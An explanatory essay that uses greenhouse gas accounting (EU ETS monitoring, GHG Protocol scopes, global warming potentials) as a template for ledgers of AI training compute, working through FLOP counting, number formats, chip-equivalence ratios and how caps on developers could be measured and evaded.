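# Greenhouse gas accounting as a template for AI compute ledgers

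## What greenhouse gas accounts record and what a compute ledger would record

Greenhouse gas accounting counts the gases that warm the climate, mainly carbon dioxide, and assigns each quantity to the plant, company or country held responsible for it. Governments and companies have done this for about three decades. The usual unit is the tonne of CO2-equivalent (CO2e), the amount of a gas, such as methane, equivalent to one tonne of carbon dioxide under a chosen metric.

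A compute ledger would similarly record how much computation each site, company and country used for AI in a given period. No such ledger yet covers the whole industry. Interest in one grew during 2026, as researchers and employees of AI companies began to argue for slowing AI development. Several of the limits they are considering apply to computation, and those limits would work only if computation were counted accurately. Emissions rules offer thirty years of experience in counting something invisible that comes from many sites with many owners, some of it under a legal cap.

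### Three sets of emissions accounts

Accounts for single plants have the most money directly at stake. In the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which began in 2005, an installation is a stationary plant, such as a power station or a cement works, that holds an emissions permit and reports as one unit. According to the European Commission, the EU caps total emissions and lowers the cap each year. It issues allowances up to the cap, each covering one tonne of CO2e, and auctions most of them and gives some away. Companies monitor their emissions, report them annually and surrender enough allowances to cover them, or pay heavy fines. A cement works that emitted 400,000 tonnes must surrender 400,000 allowances, and its owner can sell any left over or keep them for later. An electronic registry records all movements of allowances.

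In 2024 the system covered 8,704 installations, according to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), and their verified emissions were 1.03 billion tonnes. Only 567 of the installations emitted more than half a million tonnes each. The system also covered 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies, which report as companies because planes and ships have no fixed site.

The EU ETS exists to charge for pollution, so a plant's operator owes allowances for the gas the plant emits. It owes nothing for the electricity it buys, because the power station surrenders allowances for that, and nothing for what customers later do with its products. The number of tonnes counted does not depend on who owns the plant.

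The system's first years also show the risk of setting a cap before reliable accounts exist. The EU had no reliable emissions data in 2005, so governments based the caps for the three-year pilot phase on estimates. They issued more allowances than companies needed, and since nobody could carry the surplus into the next phase, the price fell to zero in 2007. The pilot did produce verified data, which the EU used to set the next cap. Emissions from the covered sectors have since fallen by more than 50%, according to the European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. The system did not cause all of that decline, since the 2008 economic crisis also cut emissions more than expected, but companies now pay every year based on these accounts.

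Most company accounts follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of rules that two non-governmental bodies, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, develop together. Trellis, a news outlet on corporate sustainability, reports that virtually every major organisation uses them. The main rulebook is the *Corporate Standard* (GHG Protocol, 2004), whose first stated aim is to help companies prepare a "true and fair account" of their emissions. Managers, investors and customers use these accounts to see how far a business depends on emitting, so they need to know about more than the emissions from its own sites. The Protocol therefore sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what the company emits directly, scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from suppliers'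 factories to customers' use of the product.

The emissions a company reports under scope 2 are also another company's scope 1 emissions. This overlap does no harm in disclosure, where nobody pays per tonne, but it would make a cap unworkable because the same tonnes would count twice. The GHG Protocol warns against using the *Corporate Standard* to quantify reductions for offsets or credits, but it invites policymakers to borrow parts of the standard for their own programmes, and some have made disclosure compulsory on that basis. The rules are still changing, and the GHG Protocol and ISO, the international standards organisation, plan to publish a joint corporate standard at the end of 2028.

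Countries keep the third set of accounts and report them to each other. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, 37 industrialised countries accepted the first legally binding limits on emissions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country sets its own target and reports on its progress. Each country's account is a yearly inventory of its whole territory, covering cars, farms and household boilers as well as large plants. A government can make laws for its territory, so other governments can hold it responsible for emissions there. Neither treaty charges plants or companies for their emissions. The EU had to create a separate instrument, the EU ETS, to meet its Kyoto targets. Until 2012, the ETS had a cap for each country rather than one for the whole Union.

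Suppose a French company owns half of a gas-fired power station in Spain. The station's operator surrenders allowances for every tonne it emits. The French company may report half of those tonnes, all of them, or none, depending on which of the GHG Protocol's rules it follows and who controls the plant. Spain's national inventory includes all of them, and a factory that buys the electricity reports some of them under scope 2. All four entries are correct, but adding them together would count the same emissions more than once. Anyone who borrows one of these rules for compute first has to ask what purpose it served in greenhouse gas accounting.

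### FLOP, training runs and caps

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train the model, chips run it over vast quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the weights a little at each step to improve the result. The whole process is called a training run. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the amount of arithmetic in a training run depends on the number of weights, the amount of data, how often the developer reuses the data, and the training method. Running the trained model for users, called inference, also takes computation.

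The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. (The plural is also FLOP, and FLOP/s is the rate per second.) Large training runs use so many FLOP that the totals are written in powers of ten. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, at a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a fast, low-precision format. About 1,600 H100s running at that speed for a year would perform 10^26 FLOP. In practice chips run below their rated speed, so a training run of that size takes more chips or more time.

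A training-compute cap is a limit on the FLOP that developers may use to train AI models. A government could set it per run, per company, per country or per period. The reasons for limiting compute, rather than something closer to the danger, are mostly practical. General performance improves predictably as developers apply more compute, and chips are physical objects that a government can find and withhold, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues add that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. That is a fair description of the capacity of a rack of chips, but it is less clearly true of a training run, because someone first has to decide which operations belong to the run.

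Whether to count discarded training runs again depends on the purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from an industry body founded by leading AI developers, uses training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. It therefore advises developers to leave out versions they trained and then discarded, since nothing from those versions is explicitly in the final model. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train each of three versions and keeps the best one. The guidance would count 10^26 FLOP for that model. An annual cap on the developer's total training would have to count all 3 × 10^26, because the developer used the chips for all three versions. The Forum's rule is sensible for deciding which models need safety tests, but a cap that used it would miss two thirds of the compute in this example.

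### Two companies, two countries, thirteen units

In this example, a developer, D, trains AI models, and a cloud company, C, rents out computing. Both have their headquarters in country X. The example covers three sites, one in X and two in country Y.

| Site | Country | Ownership, control and use | Compute (10^26 FLOP a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's own site | X | D runs it | 2 |
| C's rented site | Y | C runs it and D rents it in full | 6 |
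| Joint venture | Y | D owns 40% and C owns 60%; C operates and controls it | 5 |
| Physical total | | | 13 |

The physical total of 13 is the computation the chips performed, regardless of who it is attributed to, and any set of accounts for D, C, X and Y must be reconcilable with it.

The numbers are small to keep the arithmetic easy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, one of the largest developers, had computing capacity equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. At rated speed, those would perform about 1,090 of these units in a year. The ownership pattern is realistic, though, since cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic use.

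Suppose that all the work at these sites is training, and that D may use no more than 7 units a year. A regulator who counts only D's own site finds 2 units, which is within the limit. Adding the rented site brings D to 8 units, which is over the limit even before counting any of the joint venture. So a cap on developers needs company accounts that include computing the company does not own.

With company accounts alone, the regulator would have to trust D's figure of 8. The meters and logs are at the sites where the computing happens, and C controls the larger of these two sites. If companies and site operators both report, the regulator can compare their records. Sastry and colleagues discuss reporting by both cloud providers and developers. But if D splits a single training run between X and Y, neither site's log shows the run's total size, which is what a cap per run limits.

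The border is a further problem because Y hosts 11 of the 13 units, but neither company has its headquarters there. Officials from X cannot freely enter a data centre in Y, and a treaty between the two countries would have to settle whose limit the 11 units count against. A ledger with only one of these levels would fail at the first serious attempt to evade it.

### The call for compute accounts in late 2026

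People have asked for standard compute accounts for some time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that money and carbon emissions have accounting standards, whereas many large firms track their computing with tools they built themselves, so outsiders cannot compare the results. Standards matter more now that laws attach duties to models above a set amount of training compute, as the EU's AI Act does at 10^25 FLOP. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warned that unclear counting rules would create loopholes in such laws, and knew of only two open sets of guidelines on how to count.

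The demand became more pointed in the summer of 2026, when over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. Much of the detail has since come from one group, the AI Futures Project. Its *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. A company could meet any minimum share like these by hiding enough compute from the total, although such shares look simpler than a cap in FLOP. In November, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) called for regular reports, checked by outside auditors, on what companies use their compute for. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described a database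 in which each company logs every workload and the hours of chip time it took, which is close to the company level of a compute ledger.

Some proposals for slowing AI down don't start from compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, has suggested limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help but rank them below other proposals, partly because developers could game them. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in operation. That is about right for accounting, since there is still no generally accepted standard for counting compute. The nearest official work is on AI's environmental footprint. A list of measurement standards from the G7 French Presidency (2026) includes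 IEEE P7100, which covers compute efficiency as part of that footprint and has methods for separating AI work from other computing on shared machines. A compute ledger could use those methods regardless of what it took from the climate rules.

### Where a FLOP is unlike a tonne

Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, and much of it stays there for centuries. Scientists have measured its concentration at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958. These measurements are only a rough check on reported emissions, because oceans and land absorb about half of what people emit, and a global measurement cannot identify the emissions of a single facility. But if the world's inventories together missed a very large amount, the measurements would eventually show it.

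Compute leaves no common trace of this sort that an outsider could sample to learn the world's total. Outsiders can look for the equipment instead. As Sastry and colleagues note, large-scale AI takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electric power, and a small number of firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Outsiders can therefore use sales records and power bills to estimate the most computing a country or company could have done. They cannot tell from these records how much of it was training, since the same chips can train a model, serve customers or stand idle.

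This matters less than one might expect for the accounts of a known site. An EU power station's bill is also based on the plant's own monitoring and a verified report, not on atmospheric measurements. The problem is unreported sites. If the joint venture in Y were never entered in the ledger, the total would be 8 instead of 13, and nothing in the ledger would look wrong. Lifland therefore asks auditors both to check the compute they know about and to establish that no other compute exists.

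The other great difference is that the same amount of compute can have very different effects. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether it comes from Spain or Poland, and from one plant or a thousand, so a regulator can let companies trade allowances without caring who ends up with them. With tradable compute permits, the regulator would have to care. A single run of 10^26 FLOP will generally produce a far more capable model than a thousand runs of 10^23, though the ledger total would be the same for both. Some specialised models may be dangerous after comparatively little training. The owner of a trained model can also copy it and send it abroad, so the location of the computing may be a poor guide to where the effects occur.

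The capability gained from each FLOP also rises from year to year as algorithms improve. In climate policy, getting more output from each tonne of emissions is a goal. Under a compute cap, the same kind of progress works against the purpose, because a cap fixed in FLOP permits stronger and stronger models even if the ledger is accurate. Lifland also worries about a "software overhang". If a cap delays training runs but doesn't limit research on algorithms, improvements accumulate unused, and progress may come in a burst when the next large run goes ahead. He proposes limiting research compute as well, which would require the ledger to record what the FLOP were used for in addition to how many were used.

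## Choosing a common unit for different gases and different chips

An account that covers several gases, or several kinds of chip, needs a rate for converting each into a common unit. Governments agreed on conversion rates for greenhouse gases in the 1990s and have revised them since. Scientists and farmers still argue over the rate for methane. Compute has several competing rates but no official rate for a whole ledger.

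### How global warming potential works

Tonne for tonne, methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide. But methane lasts only about 12 years in the air on average, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so the comparison depends on the period one looks at. Global warming potential (GWP) deals with this by adding up each gas's effect over a set number of years, called the time horizon. Scientists calculate how much extra heat a kilogram of the gas would trap in each year after its release, add up the years to the horizon, and divide by the same sum for a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Fuglestvedt, Reisinger and Korecha (2023), in *Overview*, give the formula as a ratio of two integrals:

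GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ F_gas(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ F_CO2(t) dt

Here H is the horizon in years, and F(t) is the radiative forcing, the extra heat trapped t years after release.

A rough calculation shows where methane's GWP comes from. Figures in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter from the IPCC (the UN's scientific panel on climate change), imply that a kilogram of methane at first traps about 80 times as much heat as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Methane decays with a lifetime of 11.8 years, so over a century it traps as much heat as it would in 11.8 years at its initial rate. The equivalent figure for carbon dioxide is about 52 years. Over a century, methane therefore traps 80 × 11.8 ÷ 52, or about 18, times as much heat as carbon dioxide. Methane also leads to more ozone and more water vapour high in the atmosphere, which trap heat too, and including them brings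 the GWP to about 27.

Over 20 years, methane's sum falls only to 9.6 years, because most of the gas has gone by then, but carbon dioxide's falls to about 14, so methane's GWP roughly triples.

Nothing in the physics favours one horizon over another. In 1990 the IPCC presented horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years as mere "candidates for discussion", as Fuglestvedt and colleagues recall, and governments then chose 100 years for the Kyoto Protocol. Suppose a plant emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 100 tonnes of methane in a year. With GWP values that the Offset Guide (2019) lists, its total could be any of these:

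| IPCC assessment and horizon | GWP of methane | Plant's total (t CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Second (1995), 100 years | 21 | 3,100 |
| Fifth (2013), 100 years | 28 | 3,800 |
| Fifth (2013), 20 years | 84 | 9,400 |

The choice also affects which emissions the plant would cut. If it could remove either 10 tonnes of methane or 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the same money, removing the carbon dioxide would be the better choice at a GWP of 28, because the methane would count as only 280 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At a GWP of 84, the methane would count as 840 tonnes, so removing it would be better.

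Critics have attacked GWP since its introduction. It gives full weight to every year up to the horizon and none to later years. Two countries with equal CO2e totals can also cause different temperatures over that period if one emits mostly methane and the other mostly carbon dioxide. The IPCC (2007) acknowledged these faults but kept GWP because there was no agreed replacement and a policy covering several gases was very likely to work better than one covering carbon dioxide alone.

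### Why treaties fix the values

The IPCC recalculates GWPs in each major assessment. Methane's 100-year value went from 21 to 23, 25 and then 28. *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis* (Collins and Frame, 2021) traces the later changes, starting from the unrounded value of 28.5. Higher concentrations of greenhouse gases in the air raised it to 29.5, and new estimates of the heat that methane absorbs raised it to 35.2. Accounting for how the atmosphere adjusts lowered it to 30.4, and revised chemistry and a revised lifetime lowered it to 26.4. Accounting for how warming affects the carbon cycle then raised it to 27.9. Eight years of research, including some large corrections, left the value almost unchanged, with an uncertainty of plus or minus 11.

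An account cannot follow every such correction. The total for the plant in the table would have risen by 23% between the second and fifth assessments even if the plant had emitted nothing more. If each country could choose which assessment to use, their totals would not be comparable, and a country with many cattle would have a reason to choose the lower methane value of 21.

Countries therefore fix the values by formal decision under the UNFCCC, the 1992 climate treaty on which the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement build. UNFCCC's *Common metrics* traces these decisions. Countries used the values from the second assessment in Kyoto's first period and those from the fourth, published in 2007, in its second. They adopted the fifth assessment's values for the Paris rules, and in 2022 they decided that all countries must use these values in their reports under the 1992 treaty by the end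 of 2024. That decision holds until they adopt another, and they have agreed to consider by 2028 whether to update the values. A country may also report totals under another metric as extra information if it states the values it used.

The 2013 values took eleven years to become compulsory for everyone. The delay did little harm, because the changes were small compared with the uncertainty and because using the same values in every year matters more than using the latest ones. Suppose the plant halves its methane to 50 tonnes. At a GWP of 21, its total falls by 34%, from 3,100 to 2,050. At 28, it falls by 37%, from 3,800 to 2,400. Comparing the old 3,100 with the new 2,400 would show a cut of only 23%, which is wrong under either value. When the values change, the plant has to recalculate its totals for past years, which is easy only if it kept a record of the tonnes of each gas.

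The IPCC also publishes separate values for methane from fossil sources (29.8) and from other sources (27.0), because fossil methane adds new carbon dioxide to the air when it breaks down. Collins and Frame warn against using the higher value if the account already includes that carbon elsewhere. A gas company that reports all the carbon in its fuel as carbon dioxide, and then applies 29.8 to the part that leaked as methane, counts some carbon twice. The UNFCCC decision leaves out the fossil value.

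### The dispute over GWP*

If a farm emits the same amount of methane every year, the gas eventually breaks down as fast as the farm emits it, and the farm adds little further warming. A steady source of carbon dioxide keeps adding warming for as long as it runs. The 100-year GWP treats the two alike. Myles Allen, a physicist at Oxford, and several colleagues devised another metric, GWP*, to correct this. It depends mainly on how emissions have changed over the past 20 years. With the weights that Collins and Frame give, the formula for methane is:

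CO2e = 27 × (¼ × current emissions + 3¾ × increase over 20 years)

Three farms that all emit 100 tonnes of methane today would get very different results:

| Farm | Methane 20 years ago (t) | Methane now (t) | 100-year GWP (t CO2e) | GWP* (t CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 100 | 2,700 | 10,800 |
| Steady | 100 | 100 | 2,700 | 675 |
| Slowly shrinking | 107 | 100 | 2,700 | −34 |

GWP* is a better guide to temperature than the 100-year GWP. *Q&A* (Dwyer, 2025), an explainer for the news site Carbon Brief, cites the IPCC's finding that the 100-year GWP overstates the warming from constant methane emissions by a factor of three to four, and understates the warming from a new source by a factor of four to five over the first 20 years. Climate experts told Dwyer that there is "no strong debate" on the science.

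The argument is over using GWP* to set national targets. Under GWP*, the shrinking farm scores slightly below zero, although its herd still keeps the planet warmer than it would otherwise be. In June 2025, a group of climate scientists published an open letter opposing targets of "no additional warming", which build on the same reasoning. New Zealand was then considering one. RNZ (2025), the country's public broadcaster, reported a panel's finding that cutting methane by 14–24% by 2050 would meet such a target. The country's Climate Change Commission had recommended 35–47%, according to The Irish Times' *Scientists accuse Ireland and New Zealand of using accounting trick* (2025). That October, New Zealand weakened its target in line with the "no additional warming" approach.

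The next dispute was over Ireland. Inside Climate News' *Top Climate Scientists Accuse the Livestock Industry of Pushing Fuzzy Math* covers a statement by 42 scientists, who calculated that using GWP* would let Ireland emit 9 million more tonnes of CO2e between 2031 and 2035. One of them, Drew Shindell, objected that the method rewards those who already emit a lot. Rich countries could keep their large herds and have few emissions counted, while poorer countries with small herds would have large emissions counted if they expanded them.

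Allen replies that no metric determines how much a country should cut. He adds that people call a country climate-neutral once its carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, even though its past emissions still warm the planet. He argues that a methane source shrinking by 3% a decade is in the same position in terms of temperature. He is right that the target is a separate choice, but New Zealand's case shows how easily a formula can make a weaker target look sufficient. As a basis for charging emitters, GWP* would also favour those who started early. A compute cap that counted growth instead of use would likewise favour established AI companies. D, the developer in the running example, could keep using its 8 units with little counted against its cap, while a newcomer's first unit would count heavily.

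People on both sides agree that long-lived and short-lived gases should be listed separately. *Indicate separate contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases in emission targets* (2022) is by Allen, Peters and colleagues, including Shindell and Joeri Rogelj, another scientist who has warned about how countries might apply GWP*. In July 2026, 42 farming organisations from 17 countries asked governments to report agricultural methane separately from carbon dioxide, according to FarmingUK's *Farm groups call for overhaul of livestock emissions accounting* (2026). The farmers presumably hope for gentler targets, but separate figures would help their critics just as much, because anyone could then apply the metric they thought right.

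### What counts as one operation

Compute has a similar problem, because chips can do arithmetic on numbers of different lengths. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number 16. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. Training tolerates a good deal of imprecision, and major AI developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for it.

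The H100's rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second is for 8-bit numbers, and the chip is about half as fast with 16-bit ones. In a year at full speed, it could perform 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP with 8-bit numbers or 3.1 × 10^22 with 16-bit numbers. A ledger that counts operations would show twice as much compute for the 8-bit work, although the chip ran for the same time and used roughly the same power.

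US export controls adjust for number format with a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. The H100 gets about 15,800 from either its 8-bit speed (1,979 trillion operations a second × 8) or its 16-bit speed (990 trillion × 16), so the choice of format makes almost no difference. The adjustment is useful because manufacturers publish speeds in whatever format suits the product. A survey table in *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists an Achronix card with a peak speed of 86,000 billion 8-bit operations a second and an Adapteva chip with 2,050 billion 32-bit operations a second. The card's figure is 42 times the chip's before multiplying by bit length and about 10 times after.

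The measure works well for rating chips under export controls. It is less suitable for a training run, where it would count one 16-bit operation as two 8-bit operations. The extra precision helps, but it is not expected to double what the model learns.

A proposal for limiting large training runs would instead count "standard FLOP", weighting each format by roughly how much it contributes to training. The table compares these weights with a raw count and with weighting by bit length, setting one 8-bit operation to 1 in each case.

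| Format | Raw count | Standard FLOP | Bit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 16-bit | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 32-bit | 1 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Run of 10^26 operations, half 8-bit and half 16-bit | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

The differences are big enough to decide whether a company complies. D has a limit of 7 units a year, each of 10^26 FLOP. If it performs exactly 7 units of raw operations, half in each of the two formats, it meets the limit on a raw count but exceeds it in standard FLOP (7.7 units) and by bit length (10.5 units).

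Each method would also influence how companies train. A raw count would encourage a company with spare chips to use longer numbers, since the extra precision wouldn't count against its limit. Bit length would encourage it to do as much as possible in 4-bit. Standard FLOP would reduce both incentives if the weights were right, but the proposed weights are only a starting point for negotiation. Better weights could come from training the same model several times, changing only the number format, and comparing how well the resulting models predict text. Standard FLOP is the closest of the three methods to GWP because it compares operations by their effect. Its weights would probably soon be outdated, though, because 0.7 would be too low once developers learned to train better with 4-bit numbers.

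### Comparing chips

The capacity of a whole site or company is easier to count in chips than in operations, but a plain chip count can mislead. Nvidia's chief executive once spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. Epoch AI points out that he was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each package separately, so customers had received three million packages.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) avoids this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. It uses "dense" speeds, which exclude the higher figures some chips reach by skipping zeros. Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak of 1,299 trillion operations per second and the H100 has a peak of 1,979 trillion, a ratio of about 0.66, so a thousand Trainium2 chips count as about 660 H100e. Nvidia's GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e and Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3.

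In the running example, the site that D rents from the cloud company C performs 6 units a year. At rated speed, that work would take about 9,600 H100s, 14,600 Trainium2s or 3,800 GB200s. The ledger would show 9,600 H100e in each case.

Epoch chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and chose 8-bit numbers because they are now so common. Another format would usually give similar ratios between chips, since most chips slow down in proportion to the length of the numbers. The ratios change more when only some chips support the format. The H100 has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, whereas the GB200 performs 4-bit operations about twice as fast as 8-bit ones, so a GB200 is worth about five H100s on 4-bit work, compared with 2.53 on 8-bit work. The choice of format can therefore affect a chip's rating much as the choice of time horizon affects methane's, and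 a regulator should expect companies to argue for the format that suits their chips.

H100e also uses peak speed, but well-run training typically achieves only 35–50% of the peak, and this gap affects any account that records chip time. For the workload database that Dean and Larsen propose, companies would convert hours on different types of chip into a common unit such as H100e and publish the conversion ratios. Chip-hours are easier to record and check than operations, but they don't measure how much of the chips' peak speed was used. A million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed gives about 2.8 × 10^24 operations. If better software raises that to 50%, the same hours give 3.6 × 10^24. A cap in chip-hours, unlike a cap in FLOP, would allow the extra 25% of training.

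A more basic objection appeared in 2026, when specialists in AI hardware argued that operations on new chip designs are no longer comparable. FuriosaAI's chip, for example, uses tensor contraction, a larger building block than the matrix multiplication of ordinary AI chips, and does more computation for each piece of data it handles. Etched builds the structure of one kind of AI model into the silicon. Other designs keep their memory on the chip, so they spend less time waiting for data. Two chips with the same rated speed could therefore do different amounts of useful work, so these critics would track each type of chip separately instead of putting them all on one scale.

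This is a serious problem for measuring capacity in H100e, but less so for counting the compute used in a training run. A regulator can estimate the arithmetic in a run from the size of the model and the amount of data, without relying on how operations are defined for a particular chip. To measure capacity, the regulator could run a standard set of training jobs on each new chip and set its conversion ratio by how long they took. Giving up a common unit would be worse, because the regulator couldn't add up a company's compute across different chips to cap the total.

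### A conversion table for a compute ledger

Following the climate rules would mean publishing one official table, with a weight for each number format and a ratio for each chip, and requiring everyone to use it until a set date. Technical experts should calculate the values, as the IPCC does, and governments should decide when the values take effect. The values don't have to be exact. Methane's GWP has an uncertainty of about 40% but still works in national accounts because every country uses the same value.

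A compute table would need much more frequent updates than a table of greenhouse gases, because chipmakers constantly release new chips while methane stays the same. An eleven-year wait would cover several generations of hardware. Its maintainers could add new chips every few months and change existing values only in a full revision every year or two. The table would also need a rule for untested chips. A deliberately high default ratio would give owners a reason to submit them for testing.

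Companies should also keep the original records of hours by chip type and operations by number format, so that anyone with those records can recalculate past years when the table changes. If companies keep only the figures in H100e or standard FLOP, a revision will leave a permanent break in the data.

Changing how compute is counted can also tighten a cap set in FLOP. Suppose the regulator starts with a raw count and later adopts the standard-FLOP weights. D's 7 units, half 8-bit and half 16-bit, become 7.7 in the accounts, so D breaks its limit without having done any more training. The regulator would have to raise D's limit to 7.7 as well, or say openly that it was tightening the cap. Percentage targets largely avoid this problem if both years use the new table of weights.

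## Measuring emissions at one installation and compute at one data centre

A conversion table is useful only if someone knows how much gas a plant emitted or how many operations a site's chips performed. The EU ETS has a fixed procedure for determining each plant's total emissions for the year. There are two methods for estimating compute, both simple enough to do by hand, but nobody has yet built a comparable procedure around them.

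### How a gas plant arrives at its total

The operator first has to find out whether the EU ETS covers the site. A site that burns fuel is covered if its boilers, turbines and other units have a combined capacity of more than 20 megawatts of heat. A factory with boilers of 12, 6 and 4 megawatts is therefore covered, although none of them exceeds 20. Without this rule, an owner could avoid the system by replacing one large boiler with several small ones. Units under 3 megawatts don't count towards the 20, however, so a site with seven boilers of 2.9 megawatts each could still stay outside the system.

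The operator of a covered site then writes a monitoring plan and submits it to the national authority for approval. The requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), since amended several times. The plan lists what the plant burns, the meters that measure it, their accuracy and the people responsible for the data. Any significant change of method needs new approval, so an operator can't wait for the year's results and then pick the method that gives the lowest total.

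Each fuel or raw material that causes emissions is a source stream, and the plan has to cover all of them. Suppose a power station burns 10,000 terajoules of natural gas a year and keeps a diesel generator for emergencies. The gas is a major source stream, which the operator has to measure properly. The diesel emits so little that a cautious estimate is enough. At this plant, the operator can estimate streams that together emit less than 2% of the total, or about 11,000 tonnes, but their emissions still count towards the total.

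Next comes a choice between calculating emissions from the fuel and measuring them in the chimney. For the gas, the calculation is:

10,000 TJ × 56.1 tonnes of CO2 per TJ = 561,000 tonnes of CO2

This calculation assumes that all the carbon burns. The 56.1 is a standard factor for natural gas, and a plant of this size would normally have to analyse its own gas instead. With continuous measurement, instruments in the chimney record the concentration of carbon dioxide and the flow of flue gas. The operator multiplies the two for each hour and adds up the results for the year. The operator generally also has to calculate emissions from fuel use as a check.

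One advantage of calculation is that companies already meter fuel to pay for it. The operator may use its supplier's invoices, provided the two companies are independent and the figures are at least as reliable as its own. The supplier loses money if the meter reads low and the buyer does if it reads high, so each has a reason to catch the other's errors.

The accuracy required depends on the plant's size. For the amount of gas burned, the limits are:

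| Category | Average emissions (t CO2e a year) | Permitted uncertainty | Limit if greater accuracy is infeasible or too costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 50,000 | 5% | 7.5% |
| B | Over 50,000, up to 500,000 | 1.5% | 5% |
| C | Over 500,000 | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The power station is in category C, so its permitted uncertainty is 1.5%, or about 8,400 tonnes. This is how far the meter might be out in either direction over the year, with 95% confidence. The regulation forbids figures that are systematically or knowingly inaccurate, so the operator can't use this margin to report 8,400 tonnes too few.

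To decide whether better equipment is too costly, the authority values each tonne of improved accuracy at €80 and compares the result with the equipment's annual cost. Going from 2.5% to 1.5% at the power station is worth 5,610 tonnes, or about €449,000 a year, so the operator must buy a meter that achieves this if its annual cost is lower. At a plant that emits 20,000 tonnes, the same gain of one percentage point would be worth only €16,000. The rule sensibly concentrates effort on the plants where errors matter most.

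Meters also fail, and the rules for filling the gaps deliberately lean towards overstating emissions, so operators rarely save allowances by losing data. If an instrument in the chimney misses an hour of carbon dioxide readings, the operator enters the average concentration plus twice the standard deviation (a measure of how much the readings usually vary). If the standard deviation is 5% of the average, each missing hour counts as 10% above average, and a ten-day failure at the power station adds about 1,500 tonnes. At €80 an allowance, that would cost about €120,000. If an operator submits no verified report, the authority makes a conservative estimate of its emissions.

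### Two ways to measure a training run

The first way to estimate a run's compute starts from the hardware. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. For 100,000 H100s that run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, this gives:

100,000 × 7.8 million seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

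The second way starts from the model. Developers divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As the model processes a token, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its weights. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations per weight per token. For a model with a trillion weights and 50 trillion tokens of training data:

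6 × 10^12 weights × 5 × 10^13 tokens = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

The two results differ by less than 3%, but this is strong confirmation only if the 40% utilisation figure doesn't depend on the developer's token count. Developers often calculate utilisation by dividing the operations the model needed by the operations the chips could have performed at full speed. If developer D claims half the tokens it really used, its calculated utilisation will also be half the true figure. The two estimates of compute will then agree perfectly, though both will be half the true amount.

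A regulator therefore needs evidence of utilisation that doesn't depend on the developer's account of the model. Common monitoring software reports how much of the time a chip is busy, but a chip can be busy all day while reaching only 40% of its peak speed. Assuming a typical value doesn't help much either, because the range is wide. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts utilisation at 20% to 60% for language models. At those rates, the 100,000 chips in the example could have performed anything from 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in their 90 days.

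### Why the estimates diverge

Erben and colleagues wrote their study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In 23 cases where both kinds of estimate were possible, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Honest developers can easily end up with a gap this large.

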